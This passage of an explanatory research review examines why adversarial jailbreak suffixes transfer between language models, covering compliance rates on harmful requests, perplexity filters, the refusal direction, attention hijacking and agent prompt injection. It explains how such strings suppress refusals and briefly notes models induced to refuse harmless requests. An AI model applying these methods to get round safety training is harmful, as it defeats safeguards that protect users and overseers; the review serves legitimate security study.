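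The strings may share only a way of burying English in noise. One of the arithmetic problems is about a girl called Carly who collected starfish, and its converted version still contains "seastar", "collected", "arms" and the numbers. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original. Performance was much worse when they removed those tokens from both the starting text and the candidates, though a language with its own words would not need the English ones. They suspect that a better search could do without the original tokens, but nobody seems to have shown this.

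The paper does respond to the objection that models merely pick out keywords. Prompts that kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, with random tokens added, gave between 16% and 28% accuracy on the arithmetic problems across four models, while the searched strings scored between 41% and 75%. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because in the printed example the shortened starfish problem is missing the number 14, and nobody could solve it without that number.

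*How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore, where five of the paper's twelve authors work, goes further than the evidence when it says that the language that models understand "isn't really ours at all". It also gives the models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems as 61.6%, but that figure is the percentage of their accuracy on the English versions that they kept. The experiments support the narrower but still surprising claim that models can recover much of the content of an English sentence from a version that most people would find unreadable.

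### Easy to detect, and not the only option

Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on jailbreak suffixes for five open models. The filters caught at least 99% of the prompts containing suffixes but also flagged roughly one in ten ordinary requests, which is too many for a filter that blocks everything it flags. Perplexity filters don't work against jailbreaks written in fluent prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran 3,000 tests of one filter on such jailbreaks, and it flagged none of them.

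A search that also rewards fluency can find readable prompts instead of gibberish. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) showed this with harmless questions on a model of about one billion parameters. At least for such questions, then, the model does not require a gibberish code.

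## Why the strings carry over between models, and what they do inside one

The best argument for a shared machine language is that suffixes can transfer between models. If a suffix developed on one company's model also works on another company's, both models seem to respond to something in it that people miss. The strength of this evidence depends on how often suffixes transfer and whether there is a simpler explanation.

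### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chatbots, and then added them to 388 harmful requests that they sent to commercial models. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
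| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People often quote the last row, which counts a request as answered if any of the four strings worked. That reasonably measures what a determined attacker could achieve, but the idea of a shared language should be tested one string at a time. The suffix from both families worked on 47.4% of requests for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for GPT-4 and 1.8% (about seven of 388) for Claude 2. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any suffix, so the suffix added about 21 percentage points.

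The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are somewhat inflated because its replies varied between attempts and the researchers counted a success if any reply complied. Claude's figures may be too low because its chat website seemed to filter out some requests before they reached the model.

Zou and colleagues also joined three suffixes into one long string. GPT-4 complied with only 24.2% of the requests that ended with this string, and more often replied with a clarifying question. So at least some of the time, GPT-4 responded to the string as it would to ordinary nonsense.

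### Simpler explanations

Vicuna learned partly from ChatGPT's replies, so it is something like a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. They propose making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether suffixes would transfer better to those models, but they did not test this.

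The paper's own table only partly supports the explanation. The suffix optimized on Vicuna alone did about as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM 2, which had no known role in Vicuna's training. The generous scoring may account for some of PaLM 2's figure, but probably not all of it.

Nicholas Carlini, another of the paper's authors, offered a broader explanation in an August 2023 talk that Science News quotes. He sees commercial models as much the same kind of model, despite their large differences in size, because "they're all training on large chunks of the internet". If many models learn the same associations between tokens, a string that relies on those associations should work on many of them.

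This comes fairly close to the idea of a shared language, except that each model would have learned the associations separately, from text that people wrote. Some of what the models share is English, so a suffix containing a readable instruction to start with "Sure" could transfer for that reason alone. But the plain English version of that instruction raised compliance by only about four or five points on the GPT models and not at all on the others, so the rest of the suffix must matter too.

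### Later tests disagree

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. The type of alignment training made a large difference. Models trained to refuse by imitating example replies were easy to jailbreak, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new requests from five subject areas. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the researchers ran the search directly on them. The "not universal" in the title therefore refers to transfer between models, since the suffixes found on the weaker models were fairly universal across requests.

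A workshop paper from the same year, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It started with 50 suffixes from Llama-2, each found using only one request. The best one worked on 92% of harmful requests to Llama-2. Others from the set worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5. The Llama-2 result is hard to reconcile with what Meade and colleagues found, because Llama-2 is one of the models that learned from comparisons.

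Part of the disagreement may come from selection, because these are the best results out of 50. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) show how widely suffixes vary in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using one request for each, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on over 2% of the requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A researcher who reported a typical suffix from this collection would seem to contradict one who reported the best. These figures are for different requests to one model, but picking the best suffix would inflate the reported transfer between models in the same way.

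Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. Some suffixes failed on the request used to make them but worked on others. A suffix was only slightly more likely to carry over to a request with a similar meaning, and similarity explained at most about 5% of the variation. So the suffixes don't seem to encode much about their original requests. They could still carry a general message, such as "comply", that would suit any topic.

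Transfer between models can also be lopsided. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, a model from Alibaba, than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that suffixes from four other open models never worked on Llama-2, while suffixes from other models worked on Vicuna 15% to 25% of the time.

This is some evidence against a shared language but does not rule it out, because two models could interpret a string the same way and only one of them comply. Compliance rates depend on both how well a model interprets a string and how readily it then complies. Separating the two requires looking inside the models.

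### Newer models

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their preliminary results before publishing. A week after the paper came out, ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that one of the published strings no longer worked on ChatGPT or Bard. The researchers said they had thousands more. A company can block a known string without changing how its model responds to similar ones, so we can infer little from one string's failure about whether the underlying weakness remained.

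*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested new strings from the same kind of search, GCG. They succeeded on a single try for 98% of requests to GPT-3.5, 13% to GPT-4o and 1% to Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-3.5 seems to have stayed just as vulnerable to this kind of attack, while later models resist it much better.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers a related attack, in which the string is placed in material that an AI agent reads and is meant to divert the agent from the user's task. Strings from a small Qwen model carried over mostly to other Qwen models, so if they belong to a language, it is mostly one shared within that family. They worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

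Neither set of figures shows how vulnerable the strongest models are now. The newest models tested date from 2025, and neither test shows what would happen if someone ran the search directly on a commercial model.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and updates it in a series of steps called layers. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one region and harmless ones in another, the line from one average to the other gives a direction:

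$$r = \text{average activations (harmful)} - \text{average activations (harmless)}$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated this direction for 13 open chatbots with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the models' activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, in one case on the grounds that explaining the benefits of yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

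They then studied one adversarial suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The random tokens were a control, because adding any text might change the activations. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the bare requests and for those with random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

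The researchers traced this change to attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention is made up of many units called heads, and the researchers examined the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. Normally these heads drew mainly on the harmful request. With the suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

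In this experiment, the suffix weakened a signal for refusal, while random text did not. That doesn't show that the model represented the suffix as harmless or as permission to answer. Arditi and colleagues note that they studied only one suffix on one model, and that the signal might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also cite earlier work led by Andy Zou, in which suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. If both results hold, a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

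Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. For every pair of a request and a suffix, they measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = (a_{\text{request}} \cdot r) - (a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot r)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations just before the reply, and the dot product measures how far they extend along the refusal direction. A suffix with a larger push was more likely to work on new requests in all four models. Push was the strongest predictor in three of them, but in Vicuna, how strongly the request pointed towards refusal without the suffix mattered more. These two factors and sideways movement in the activations together explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in success.

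This result is only a partial explanation. A model with a weak refusal signal just before its reply will naturally refuse less often, but the result doesn't explain why certain tokens weaken the signal. It does help explain why a suffix can work on unrelated requests, because the suffix only needs to weaken a signal that they all produce.

### Attention just before the reply

Chatbot software inserts a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes work through these tokens. They used attention knockout, a method that blocks one route for information inside a model and leaves the rest intact.

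Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 and blocked the fixed tokens between the prompt and the reply from drawing on the suffix in any layer. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the opening words of the reply from drawing on the suffix made only a few fail. The suffix therefore has most of its effect through those few fixed tokens, before the model writes anything.

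To check whether the block worked only by preventing the compliant opening that the search aims for, the researchers wrote that opening into the reply and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the block still made over 60% of the jailbreaks fail. The suffixes apparently do more than produce the opening, although that was all the search rewarded.

They also tried the reverse with 300 pairs of attempts, each pair containing one failed and one successful attempt at the same request. They copied what attention had added at the fixed tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded, although their text had not changed.

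To measure how much a suffix contributes at this point, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score:

$$\text{dominance} = \frac{s \cdot y}{y \cdot y}$$

Here $y$ is everything that attention adds at the last fixed token, and $s$ is the part that comes from the suffix. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the text (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest scores 0.25. The scores of all the parts add up to 1.

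GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high on dominance as any other kind of added text in the comparison, which included random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and human-written jailbreaks. The request's own contribution almost vanished in many layers. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of up to 0.55, depending on the layer. This held even when the researchers measured dominance only in refused attempts, so the score doesn't just reflect whether an attempt succeeded.

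Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections between the user's message and the fixed tokens cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models. Scores on two ordinary tests fell by at most about two percentage points. This is good evidence that the suffixes depend on these connections.

Handwritten jailbreaks are the most important comparison for the language question. They are in English and rely on what they tell the model to do, yet they do not dominate in this way. GCG suffixes seem to work partly because their contribution is so strong. But the model still has to use the request to answer it, so some information about the request must reach the reply by other routes.

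Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open what that contribution represents. A high score could come from noise that drowns out the request or from something that works like an order to comply. Dominance also doesn't explain every successful jailbreak, since Eddoubi and colleagues found some in which most of the attention stayed on the request.

### Signs of meaning

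An older experiment on GPT-2 more directly supports the idea that models treat gibberish as meaningful. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined strings that a search had found using racist sentences as its target. In the model's internal space, these strings lay close to their target sentences and to other racist sentences the search had not used. The paper's hypothesis is that GPT-2 in effect receives a meaningful racist prompt and continues from it.

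Science News reports that the string lay closer to racist sentences than to positive sentences about racial groups. Such strings may contain ordinary words about race, but the topic alone does not explain this result. The GPT-2 case still differs greatly from the jailbreak suffixes. GPT-2 had no alignment training to overcome, and the target was text on one theme, whereas a universal suffix has to work on requests about many.

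Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared how 17 open models with up to three billion parameters process natural and optimised prompts internally. The optimised prompts were "evil twins", unreadable prompts with much the same effect as a readable one, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks. For the two models whose training text the researchers could search, the twins' tokens were mostly rarer than those in the natural prompts. The researchers suggest that models may have learned too little about some of these tokens, which could give the tokens an unusually strong effect during optimisation.

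They then trained probes, simple classifiers that receive only a few of a model's activations, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probes did so with high accuracy, but did little better than chance when both sets of prompts were natural. The activations for the twins are clearly unusual, but this doesn't show whether the model understands either kind of prompt, since a probe could presumably also tell French prompts from English ones.

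Switching off the activations that best separated the two kinds of prompt is a better test of whether models process the twins through a separate system. In most layers, this disrupted the twins and natural prompts about equally, which gives little support to that idea. The researchers had expected the twins to be more sensitive.

Finally, they calculated what each model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In the models with chat training, a twin and its original gave similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle, and sharply more similar ones near the end. The similarity at the end is partly a result of the search, which selects twins that lead to the same replies. If a model first translated the twin into the meaning of the original and then worked from that, one might expect the predictions to agree in the middle layers too. But this method treats each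 layer as if it were the last, so its results for the middle layers are hard to interpret.
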